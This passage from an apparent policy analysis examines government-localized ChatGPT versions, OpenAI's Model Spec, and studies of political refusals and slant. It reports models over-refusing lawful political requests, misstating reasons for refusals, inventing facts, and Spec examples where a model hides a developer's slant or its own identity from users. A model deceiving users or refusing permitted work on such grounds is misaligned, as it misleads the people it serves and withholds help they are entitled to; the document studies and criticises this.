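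These promises cover products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. A shorter list of red lines covers every use of its models, including by governments. OpenAI will not let anyone use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life.

Tone and substance are easy to separate in most answers. An Emirati version could use local greetings and refer to the president as His Highness without changing any facts. Place names are harder to classify. Emiratis call the sea to their north the Arabian Gulf, while Iranians call it the Persian Gulf and regard the other name as a political provocation. OpenAI could reasonably treat the choice of name as a matter of language. But Iran has controlled three islands there since 1971, and the Emirates claims them. A version that called them "occupied Emirati islands"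 without mentioning Iran's claim would change the substance of the answer, because it would present one side of the dispute as fact.

### What the Model Spec protects

The localization policy relies on the Model Spec, a long public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the edition of 27 October 2025, ranks instructions by authority, so that a model knows which to follow when two of them conflict:

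- Root rules bind everybody, and even OpenAI's own messages to the model cannot override them. One of them forbids helping anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or groups.
- System rules bind customers and users, but OpenAI can change them for a particular product. The duty to obey local law and the duty to disclose legal omissions are both system rules.
- Developer instructions come from a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models.
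- User-level rules are defaults that a user or a developer can override with an explicit instruction. They include objectivity and not lying.
- Guidelines are defaults that give way even to hints from the context. "No topic is off limits" is a guideline.

A ministry that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models is a developer in this scheme. Its standing instructions take priority over requests from the citizens who use the chatbot, and the ministry can use them to turn off the model's objectivity.

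In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. The approved answer is a plain no, followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. In another example, a company tells a chatbot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. In the approved answer to a user who asks, Fred says it isn't sure.

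A developer who uses such answers to deceive people may break OpenAI's separate usage policies, and OpenAI can then act against the developer's account. The user's protection therefore depends on OpenAI finding out and being willing to discipline a customer, which is hard to count on when the customer is a government.

OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it expects those who impose "overly restrictive rules" on their users to lose those users to competitors. This argument is reasonable for recipe apps, where users can easily switch. But a resident who dislikes the permit office's assistant cannot apply to a competing permit office, and an official normally has to use the software the department provides.

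#### ChatGPT and everything else

For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI accepts stricter limits. Localization must not override any rule above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT accounts to accept the same limits but does not require them to, saying the limits may not make sense in every case. It adds that anyone can still use the consumer version, which is a safeguard as long as the government doesn't block it and people have a reason to compare it with the government's version.

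Malta's arrangement looks good by this standard. People there appear to receive ordinary ChatGPT Plus, so all of OpenAI's consumer promises should apply to them even though their government arranged the subscription.

The limits have a gap even for ChatGPT. "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, so on a literal reading localization could override it. The Spec illustrates the guideline with a question about Tiananmen Square. Refusing to answer breaks it, and so does praising the square's cultural importance while omitting the massacre. OpenAI could hardly defend either response in a localized ChatGPT, and the evasive one would also break the higher-ranking rule on objectivity. But a polite refusal contains no biased facts, and the guideline against it is the weakest kind of rule in the Spec.

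The Spec also forbids the model to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", for example by concealing relevant facts or leaving out certain viewpoints. Read literally, this doesn't cover a government's agenda. Users would be safer if OpenAI deleted "of its own".

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* made a further promise that in ChatGPT the company will never use system messages, which are its own instructions to the model, "to intentionally compromise objectivity". That promise alone does not cover changes made through post-training, the method that Semafor described for the Emirates. The localization policy covers most of what the promise leaves out, since it limits what localization may change by any method.

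OpenAI has updated the Spec since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* describe the updates of December 2025 and August 2026, which mostly concern teenagers, questions with false premises and the model's own limits. The notes list no change to the rules on local law or localization, though both updates included small edits that they do not describe.

The Spec also partly describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave in the future. OpenAI usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of what the models do, and acknowledges that they do not yet follow it fully. A biased answer in Dubai might therefore be an ordinary training failure rather than a concession to the government. OpenAI has released tests that measure how well its models follow the Spec, and the document at least gives outsiders a written standard to hold the company to.

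### The exception for local law

Emirati law bans content that damages the state's reputation. This covers much of what a critic of the government might want to say, so a chatbot that strictly obeyed the law would leave out many of the same facts as one that followed the monarchy's line. The exception for legal compliance could therefore make the promise about facts mostly ineffective.

Someone who asks ordinary ChatGPT how the Emirati government treats its critics might get a partial answer, with a note that Emirati law prevents it from including some criticism of the state. She would know to look elsewhere for the rest, but the law would still have changed the balance of facts she received. When a law bans one side of a dispute, OpenAI can keep its promise to disclose the omission, but it cannot fully keep its promise not to change the balance of facts.

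How much the assistant omits depends largely on how broadly OpenAI interprets a law. In Albergotti's example, a country prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law, even though asking about rights is not promotion. A company that wants to avoid trouble will read a vague law broadly, and users will see its cautious interpretation presented as the law itself. The Spec calls only for a notice to state the type of information omitted and the rationale. If each notice also named the article of the law, a lawyer or a journalist could check whether the article required the omission.

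Under the Spec, local law does not override the red lines, and the model should still provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse where necessary. A gay man in Dubai who asks what to do after a possible exposure to HIV should get medical advice, whatever the law prohibits. If a law also banned telling users that material had been left out, refusing to answer would fit the Spec better than omitting the material silently. OpenAI could go further and withdraw the product, but it has not promised to.

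#### Why an instruction can be quieter than a law

If Emirati law forbids part of an answer, the model must show users a notice that something is missing. Developers cannot turn this notice off, because a system rule requires it. But the rule covers only omissions required by law. If no law applies and a ministry instructs its own chatbot to avoid a subject, the ministry can decide whether users see a notice. A government can therefore hide an omission more easily by writing an instruction than by passing a law.

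OpenAI could fix this by requiring the same notice whenever a public body tells a model to withhold information from the public. The rule would need exceptions, for example for police investigations and other people's tax records. A tax office's chatbot could also reasonably decline to discuss football without giving a reason. The notice matters when the chatbot is meant to cover the subject and the government has removed part of the answer.

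### Can the political line and the policy both hold?

Whether the reported aim conflicts with OpenAI's published rules depends on who is using which product.

| Situation | What the political line would call for | Do OpenAI's rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| An official asks the government version for a speech in praise of the monarchy | A one-sided speech | Yes, and ordinary ChatGPT would write it too |
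| An official asks the government version why foreign critics object to a new law | An answer that plays down the objections | Yes, if the government has instructed the model to do so |
| A resident asks ordinary ChatGPT for criticism that Emirati law forbids | Silence or praise | An omission with a notice, but no hidden praise |
| A resident asks ordinary ChatGPT for criticism that the law allows | An answer that plays down the criticism | No |
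| A pupil asks for the same criticism through a school's account | An answer that plays down the criticism | Probably, because the consumer limits are optional for schools |
| A ministry wants messages that use the fears of one ethnic group to win its support | Targeted persuasion | No, for any customer |

The policy and the tuned version can coexist if the tuned version stays inside government offices, as OpenAI's officials described it, because the policy's promise of balanced facts applies to consumers, not to ministry officials at work.

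A government may not benefit from giving its own staff a chatbot that follows a political line. An official who advises on a new law needs to know what its critics think, and a chatbot that plays down their objections would make the advice worse. A political line is more useful in text for the public, such as press releases, letters to residents and school materials. The notices help very little there, even where they apply, because they appear in the answer to the official who requested the text, and the official can delete them before anyone else reads it.

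Pupils deserve the closest attention because the five-year agreement with Inception42 covers schools. A pupil who sees the ChatGPT name will probably assume it is the same version everyone else uses. There is no evidence that any Emirati school has a politically slanted version, but OpenAI's published limits would not clearly prevent one.

OpenAI's red line against "scaled" manipulation might prohibit a government from giving a national assistant a hidden political slant. If a government gave its whole population a chatbot that quietly favoured the monarchy in millions of conversations, that would be a clear example of manipulation at scale. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways to steer people. But it allows the hidden slant in its example about affirmative action, so it does not regard every undisclosed slant as manipulation. It has not explained how it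 distinguishes customization from manipulation, and it would have to judge the case itself while the government was its customer. On the most natural reading, a national assistant with a concealed political slant would cross this red line, and the red line would mean little if OpenAI allowed one anyway.

### Estonia's student version

Localization can also be fairly uncontroversial. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes the country's curricula and teaching methods. A student who asks about photosynthesis gets an explanation that fits her lessons and exam, which is what she, her school, her government and OpenAI all want.

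The most common conflict will probably be about homework. A student working late may want a finished essay, while her school wants the assistant to ask her questions until she can write it herself. If the assistant asks the questions, it puts the school's preference above hers. Few people would object, because she knows what the school is doing and may be grateful for it later.

History could cause more serious disagreements. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, and Russia's government rejects that description. Some families in Estonia's large Russian-speaking minority may also tell the story differently at home. On this point the curriculum agrees with most historians, so an assistant that follows it is not distorting the facts. A good assistant would also explain to a student why her grandmother remembers the period differently.

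OpenAI's rules give Estonian students weaker protection than Maltese adults. The students use a version of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to educational institutions, and those institutions can depart from the consumer limits. The same rules would apply to a school in the United Arab Emirates. Estonian students' main protection is their country's free press, its elections, and teachers who can complain without fear.

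### What other vendors allow

Other companies' rules cover different parts of the problem, so they are hard to compare directly. In 2024 Anthropic began to allow selected government agencies some uses that it forbids to other customers, such as analysing foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on censorship, disinformation and domestic surveillance for those agencies. Anthropic's rule is clearer than OpenAI's about what a government may do with a model, but it concerns customers' conduct, and an ordinary user cannot learn from it whether an answer omits something because of local law.

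Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, where customers can apply to loosen the standard content filters. A government with a good reason, such as analysing evidence of violent crimes, can get a less restricted model this way. Google has long published counts of government requests to remove content from its services. These counts work well for videos and search results, which exist before anyone complains about them. They would not show the effect of a government's request to change a model, because a single request could alter millions of future answers.

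xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts in 2025. Anyone can read them and see whether they contain a political instruction, which is more than most vendors offer for that layer, but they reveal nothing about post-training. The French company Mistral lets people download some of its models and modify them. A government that uses one of these can train it to praise the president without asking Mistral, so a promise from Mistral about localization would not restrain it.

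Governments' ability to switch suppliers limits what any vendor's policy can achieve. MiniMax supplied the base for one of Saudi Arabia's models, and a government that OpenAI refuses can look for a similar arrangement. But it might have to accept a weaker model, and a policy can still protect the people who use the better one.

### Bargaining power

Written rules matter less if a vendor cannot afford to enforce them. The Emirates has unusual influence over OpenAI, and most of it has nothing to do with the number of people who use ChatGPT there. The country has about 11 million residents. If every one of them, including the babies, paid for ChatGPT Plus at 20 dollars a month, OpenAI would receive

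11 million × 20 × 12 ≈ 2.6 billion dollars a year.

According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of 20 to 30 billion dollars. Albergotti described the Emirates as a regular stop on Altman's fundraising trips since 2023 and expected it to matter again as Altman sought a further 50 billion dollars. MGX's purchase of OpenAI shares in October 2025 is weaker evidence of influence because it was a secondary sale, in which the money went to earlier shareholders rather than to OpenAI. It still gave a company with ties to the ruling family a stake in OpenAI, which the sale valued at 500 billion dollars.

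The main problem is that the same small group of people appears in several roles. G42 is OpenAI's partner in the data centre and in the tuned version of ChatGPT, the parent of the company that brings OpenAI's models to schools, and a backer of one of OpenAI's shareholders. G42's chairman is also the national security adviser. If OpenAI refused to soften an answer about the ruling family, it would be refusing someone who could affect all these relationships at once. Nobody has shown that an investor has asked for such a change, but an investor may not need to if employees already know which answers would cause trouble.

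OpenAI has considerable power too. Few countries can build a leading model, and the Emirates still came to OpenAI after spending years developing its own Arabic models. The November agreements deepen this dependence, since a permit office that has rebuilt its procedures around one company's models cannot replace them quickly. The computing runs on chips inside the Emirates, which keeps the data in the country and makes it easier for Emirati courts to reach, but the chips are not much use without the model. Either side could hurt the other badly by ending the agreements, so both have a reason to settle disagreements quietly. Although this is good for business, it is rather bad for users because they would not hear about the compromise.

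The United States could, in principle, make protection for users a condition of allowing chip exports to the Emirates. American export rules let it influence how many advanced Nvidia chips reach the country, and OpenAI developed Stargate UAE "in close coordination with the U.S. government". OpenAI's announcement focuses on Emirati investment in America, including an earlier commitment of 1.4 trillion dollars, and on American technological leadership. It does not mention what Emirati residents may ask a chatbot. American agencies that buy from OpenAI may ask which changes it has made for other governments, but they would do so to protect their own purchases.

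Reputation may be a stronger restraint. Albergotti thought the immediate risk for a company that censors content abroad was bad press. A published policy raises this risk, because a journalist who finds a hidden omission in ChatGPT can quote the promise it breaks. The restraint is much weaker for a government version that journalists cannot use.

Employees can object as well. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose changes to it, and skilled staff who dislike a decision can easily find work at a rival. But employees can only object to what they know about. Many people see a change to the public Spec, while only a small team might see a few examples added to the post-training of one customer's model.

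Competition gives OpenAI a reason to be honest with residents of the Emirates, because those who distrust ChatGPT can try another company's chatbot. But it also lets the government threaten to choose a more compliant vendor. OpenAI would find it easier to refuse if its main rivals had publicly committed to the same rule, for example that no government may buy a concealed political slant in a product for the public. A government could still train an open model on its own, but it could no longer pressure one leading company by threatening to switch to another.

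## What tests of refusals and slant have found, and whether slant changes opinions

OpenAI's rules on omissions and slant protect users only if outsiders can catch breaches, which they have to do by putting questions to a model and scoring its answers. The largest published tests cover ordinary commercial models, not versions commissioned by governments. They still found a good deal of deference to governments that had bought nothing from the company that made the model, which makes it harder to tell how much deference a government deal adds.

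### Protest flyers and limericks

The broadest recent test is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 the Board's researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two requests were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two asked the model to justify or satirize violence. Each request had four possible targets in each of ten places, including a named leader and the government as a whole, and the researchers repeated everything five times. That makes

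7 × 4 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 14,000

requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable answer.

Of the ten places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey punish criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no laws against it or hardly enforce them. The models refused 34 percent of requests for critical material about the first group and 14 percent about the second. The researchers sent the requests in English from an internet address in Australia, where such criticism is legal.

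| Model | Refusals about places that allow criticism | Refusals about places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google makes both Gemini models and answers to the same governments for both, yet one refused 30 percent of the requests about restrictive countries and the other refused none. Foreign speech laws therefore don't automatically lead to refusals, and how the company built each model must matter too.

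The Board calculated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. This overall estimate is imprecise because it covers only ten places. The plausible range runs from 2.75 to 27, though even the low end would be a clear difference.

Taiwan has robust protections for speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Taiwan's own laws can't be the reason. Taiwan is a delicate subject, mainly because of Beijing, and the model may have learned that from its training text. The Board's table on Taiwan seems to list several other models' figures under the wrong names, since they match the averages in its text only when reassigned. If so, DeepSeek-V3 shows a similar jump, from under 3 percent for the other four places to 25 percent for Taiwan.

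The reasons the models gave were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 once refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president and wrote that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it made the flyers about President Trump and King Charles five times out of five. Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, when it declined to criticize the king of Thailand for a user in Australia. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. If the model writes its own legal notice, the notice may therefore name a law that had nothing to do with the refusal.

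On the opinion questions, the models refused 41 percent of the time both for governments that allow criticism and for those that punish it. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments that allow criticism, but also more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against those that punish it. They gave that second answer 232 times and mentioned risk in their reasoning in 57 percent of those cases, compared with 12 percent for the governments that allow criticism. The question was whether there were good reasons to protest, and the danger of prison doesn't remove those reasons, although a warning about it is useful to somebody in Riyadh.

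Both DeepSeek models clearly favoured the Chinese authorities. DeepSeek-V3 did so in all 60 cases where it gave an opinion on them. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its cases, but favoured Turkey's authorities only 2 percent of the time.

The Board tested models through developer APIs, so the finished apps may respond differently. Companies have also released newer models since March.

### The same request with another city in it

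A flyer against the Thai king and a flyer against Chile's president differ in more than the local law. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences by setting each request for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between versions. Each setting had 72 requests, and the table shows how often each group of models explicitly refused them in English.

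| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined to help with the same petition and pointed the user to official channels.

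The American row is more relevant to most national assistants that a government might buy abroad. American companies do not need Beijing's approval, yet their models refused more than a fifth of requests about China while helping with nearly all of the same requests about democracies. An assistant can therefore put a foreign government's preference above its user's even when that government is neither the vendor's own nor its customer.

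Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request involved organizing other people. The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organize people and 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7 percent of requests to organize people in support of the government. This fits the older finding that Chinese social media censors mainly targeted collective action. But those censors allowed most criticism, whereas the models refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone.

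The models could tell criticism that organized people from criticism that didn't. When the researchers asked them only to label the requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly recognized 95 percent of the criticism that didn't organize anybody, and the fourth refused to label some of the requests. Their developers may have accepted the unnecessary refusals because a forbidden answer could get them into more trouble.

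General claims about "Chinese models" and "American models" are less certain than these results. Liu and colleagues also compared how the two groups handled harmful political requests and equally harmful requests on other subjects. The gap between the groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for politics, but with only eight models, chance could easily have produced this difference. It also disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The experiment with city names avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself.

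### Refusals, evasions and false answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, holding 100 separate conversations with most of the models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 3 percent.

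DeepSeek also gave a completely inaccurate answer about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. In some of these answers the model disputed the question, in others it left out the main point, and in a few it made things up. One Chinese model described the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology, which a schoolchild who didn't know who Liu was might believe.

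Restrictions can also block answers on harmless subjects. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suspect it refused because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

#### Scoring a refusal

Most refusals are easy to spot. Pan and Xu searched short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and their results matched other ratings more than 90 percent of the time. The Oversight Board trained software on 1,090 answers that people had labelled, and its results on a separate sample matched those of human reviewers 97 percent of the time.

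The definition of a refusal affects the result more than the software does. The Board counted a limerick with nothing negative about its target as a refusal, because the user had asked for satire. A simple search for "sorry" would have counted it as help. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23 percent of the political answers avoided the request without refusing it, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would have made the models look far more helpful in Chinese than they were.

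A refusal can also mean that the model lacks the information to answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* reports that, when asked about political figures, the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. But in some of these refusals, the model replied that it didn't know the person. That reply is better than a made-up biography, so a tester should first check whether the model can identify the person.

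#### Scoring slant

To score a false statement, a tester needs a correct answer for comparison. Pan and Xu's automatic check for false statements matched human judgment 83 percent of the time, noticeably less often than their check for refusals. To score an omission, the tester needs a list of facts that a good answer would contain, and reasonable people will disagree about that list. Slant is even harder to score because every sentence in a slanted answer can be true. For example, an answer that calls a government "stable" and one that calls it "unchanging" may rest on the same facts.

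Researchers therefore usually compare two answers instead of grading one. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into one language and asked nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was originally in Chinese, to pick the one more favourable to China's government. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they did so about half the time, as they would by guessing, so the Chinese answers weren't simply more positive overall.

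A score of 75 percent means the Chinese answer was more favourable three quarters of the time, but it doesn't show by how much. Those answers could each contain one extra polite adjective, or they could deny a massacre. The comparison also doesn't show which version is closer to the truth, since English text about China has its own slant. To find out what users lose, a tester has to go back to listing particular facts.

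Software can help with the volume. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* introduced a program that distinguishes sanitized Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy, and found signs of bias in every model it examined. Errors at this rate make differences look smaller. If the program is right 91 percent of the time for both kinds of text and a true share p of a model's answers is sanitized, it will report a share of

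0.91p + 0.09(1 − p) = 0.09 + 0.82p.

A model with 10 percent sanitized answers would score about 17 percent, and one with 30 percent would score about 34 percent, so a real gap of 20 points would be measured as roughly 16. The program would report a 9 percent share even for a model with no sanitized answers, so one model's score means little unless it is compared with another's.

#### Tests by developers of Arabic models

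The developers of the Jais models have published safety scores that partly cover politics. *Jais 2* says one purpose of their test is to check that the model responds safely and without bias towards either side of politically sensitive content. For the next generation, *Jais 3* reports that five of the models, from the smallest to the largest, gave safe answers more than 98 percent of the time on topics especially sensitive in the Arab world. The 7-billion-parameter version did better than a small ALLaM model, a relative of the one behind Humain Chat.

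A score above 98 percent is good news for a parent or a school. But a safe answer can be bland, so the score doesn't show whether the model would list a ruler's failures if a user asked. Nacar's test of Humain Chat doesn't show this either.

### Three causes that look alike

The same evasive answer can result from any of three causes, which often occur together. A government may have ordered the refusal or the slant, directly or through a law. The vendor may have been cautious without an order. Or the training data may have contained mostly one side's account.

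#### Government orders

The evidence that government orders cause refusals is strongest in China, where the law requires companies to restrict political content. Pan and Xu found that Chinese and foreign models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics, which suggests that a general lack of skill doesn't explain the Chinese models' refusals. Each model refused somewhat more in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If one-sided Chinese training text were the whole explanation, the language of the question should have mattered more.

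Pan and Xu also noticed that ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. This suggests that the rules may have led to more refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

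#### Vendor caution

Caution is the most likely reason for many of the American models' refusals. A company may train its model to avoid content that could endanger someone, and a flyer against the Saudi government could endanger a user in Saudi Arabia. Without information about where the flyer will end up, the model responds to a student in Brisbane as it would to a dissident in Jeddah. Llama 4 Maverick gave this kind of reason when it declined to criticize Xi Jinping, mentioning that such material can be illegal in China.

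A model can treat two American parties alike and still avoid criticizing foreign rulers, so tests of balance in domestic politics may not detect this avoidance. Anthropic reported a score of 94 percent on its own test of political even-handedness, according to Fortune (2026), but Claude Sonnet 4 had the widest gap in the Oversight Board's table of results.

#### Lopsided training data

A model can learn to repeat a government's line from its training data even if nobody at the company has thought about that government. To study how this happens for China, Waight and colleagues took about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected and searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training language models. They found matches in more than 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, which is about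 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites that had copied or borrowed the text, so a developer who blocked only the official sites would have failed to block most of the documents.

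They tested whether such text changes a model by giving Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted articles from state-controlled media had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on the most scripted articles, 64,000, answered that China is a democratic country.

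This is the best causal evidence on training data, because the researchers changed only the text. It probably overstates the effect on a large commercial model, because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese, so a few thousand articles made up a large part of what it had learned in that language. But commercial models show the same pattern. An AI judge compared answers about China's leaders and institutions, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus.

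The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison for 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Malta. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its own language were compared with those in English. This method doesn't work for the Emirates because many countries share Arabic.

Small languages are the most exposed to state media in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media and looked for such material in web data used to train language models. State media made up as much as 17.8 percent of the data in Uyghur, the language of a minority in western China. A Uyghur speaker who asks an ordinary American chatbot about the region could therefore get an answer that leans on the Chinese government's account, even if the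 company has no agreement with Beijing. Fortune pointed out that this kind of evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

A developer can try to correct the balance, but this also involves political decisions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian text with extra care. They argued that Russian law suppresses other views on certain subjects, such as LGBT rights, so the state's position looks like a consensus on the Russian web. The argument is sound, but developers who identify propaganda sites from official lists, such as the one from Latvia's media regulator, let one government help decide which of another government's views to remove. Russian speakers in Latvia might reasonably want to know what the filter removed.

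Outsiders cannot easily measure the three causes separately. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a company's home region affects its training text, supported languages and moderation rules all at once. YandexGPT, for instance, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts probably make up a large part of its training data, and it also operates under Russian law.

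### How to isolate the effect of a state deal

The right comparison for an Emirati version of ChatGPT is the ordinary version of the same model, because the two share a base model, most of their training data and a vendor. If the Emirati version refused 20 percent of requests to criticize the Emirati government, that alone would prove very little, since American models refused 23 percent of Liu and colleagues' requests about China with no government deal involved.

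The government and public versions should be tested at the same time, since models change quickly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found refusal rates of 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 percent for GPT-5 between July and September 2025. A government version still running GPT-4.1 would have looked more censored than a public version running GPT-5, even if the government had requested no changes.

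Extra training can also make a model more cautious about everything. The tester should therefore include questions about a government that has no part in the deal, such as Denmark's, and calculate

effect of the deal = (local − global, on the Emirates) − (local − global, on Denmark).

In a hypothetical test, the global version leaves out the critics' main point in 30 percent of its answers about the Emirates and 10 percent of its answers about Denmark. The local version does so in 55 and 15 percent. The rate is therefore 25 percentage points higher in the local version for the Emirates and 5 points higher for Denmark, so the deal accounts for the difference of 20 points. The global version's 30 percent is also a problem for users, but caution or training data caused it, so cancelling the deal wouldn't fix it.

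The calculation can show what changed but not who wanted the change, since OpenAI could have guessed what its customer would like. Finding out would take contracts, instructions to annotators or an employee's account. A tester would also need access to the government version, which its owner has good reason to deny to a critic.

Malta would be easy to test. If people there do get ordinary ChatGPT Plus, their accounts should give the same range of answers as accounts elsewhere in the European Union, and a researcher with a few dozen volunteers could check this. South Korea's assistants have no global version to compare against, so the nearest substitute is each operator's own model without the system prompt, filters and training it added for the programme.

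### Whether slanted answers change opinions

A slanted answer does less harm if nobody believes it. Experiments suggest that many people do, at least for a while.

*Biased AI can influence political decision-making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a national assistant. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot while they formed opinions on little-known political topics and divided up a city's budget. The chatbot had a liberal slant for some, a conservative slant for others, and no added slant for a control group. After a short exchange, people with a slanted chatbot had moved their opinions and budgets towards its side, even when they belonged to the other party. People who knew more about AI moved slightly less. The topics were deliberately obscure, and people are easier to influence when they have no opinion yet. But people often turn to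 an assistant because they don't know much about a topic.

Other experiments used chatbots that argued openly for one side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested such chatbots before three national elections. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These are large effects for a single conversation, although a shift of a few points rarely changes a vote.

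Part of the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, 2025). When they contacted some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. The most persuasive chatbots put the most factual claims in their messages, and they also made more false claims. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot argue with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered two months later. The facts mostly supported the chatbot's side, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that defends a false official story.

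#### Months of daily use

None of these experiments followed people who used the same slanted assistant every day for months. A simple calculation shows how much depends on what happens over that time. Suppose one conversation moves a person by 4 points, 40 percent of the effect remains after four weeks, and the effects of separate conversations add up. With one such conversation every four weeks, the total shift would approach

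4 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 6.7 points.

With one every week, about 80 percent of the effect would remain from each week to the next, and the total effect would approach 20 points. But the effects may not simply add up. The tenth flattering answer about a minister probably changes the user's opinion less than the first, and the user may hear quite different views from friends or on television.

A national assistant also differs from these chatbots in ways that could strengthen or weaken its influence. The participants talked about politics because a researcher had asked them to, whereas most people will mainly ask an assistant about forms, homework and recipes. They might read its answers about the government only a few times a year. But they may trust those answers more if it has recently helped them with something like a tax return. The government's brand could also make its political answers more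 credible in some countries and less credible in others.

The experiments also tested chatbots that took a side. A government may prefer an assistant that leaves facts out, and users can't assess facts they never see. In the American, British, Canadian and Polish experiments, participants could look up the other side afterwards. People whose newspapers repeat the assistant's account have less chance to do that, so the effect on their opinions could fade more slowly.

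A long experiment would show more about whether slant changes opinions than another short one. Researchers could recruit several thousand people before a national assistant becomes available, help a random half of them sign up, and survey everyone over the following year, much as Chen and Yang did with students in Beijing. This would measure the effect of the assistant as a whole, including any gratitude for the free service. To separate the effect of the slant from that of gratitude, researchers would have to give some participants a version without the slant, which only the operator could provide.

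## Proposals for making the assistant answer to its users

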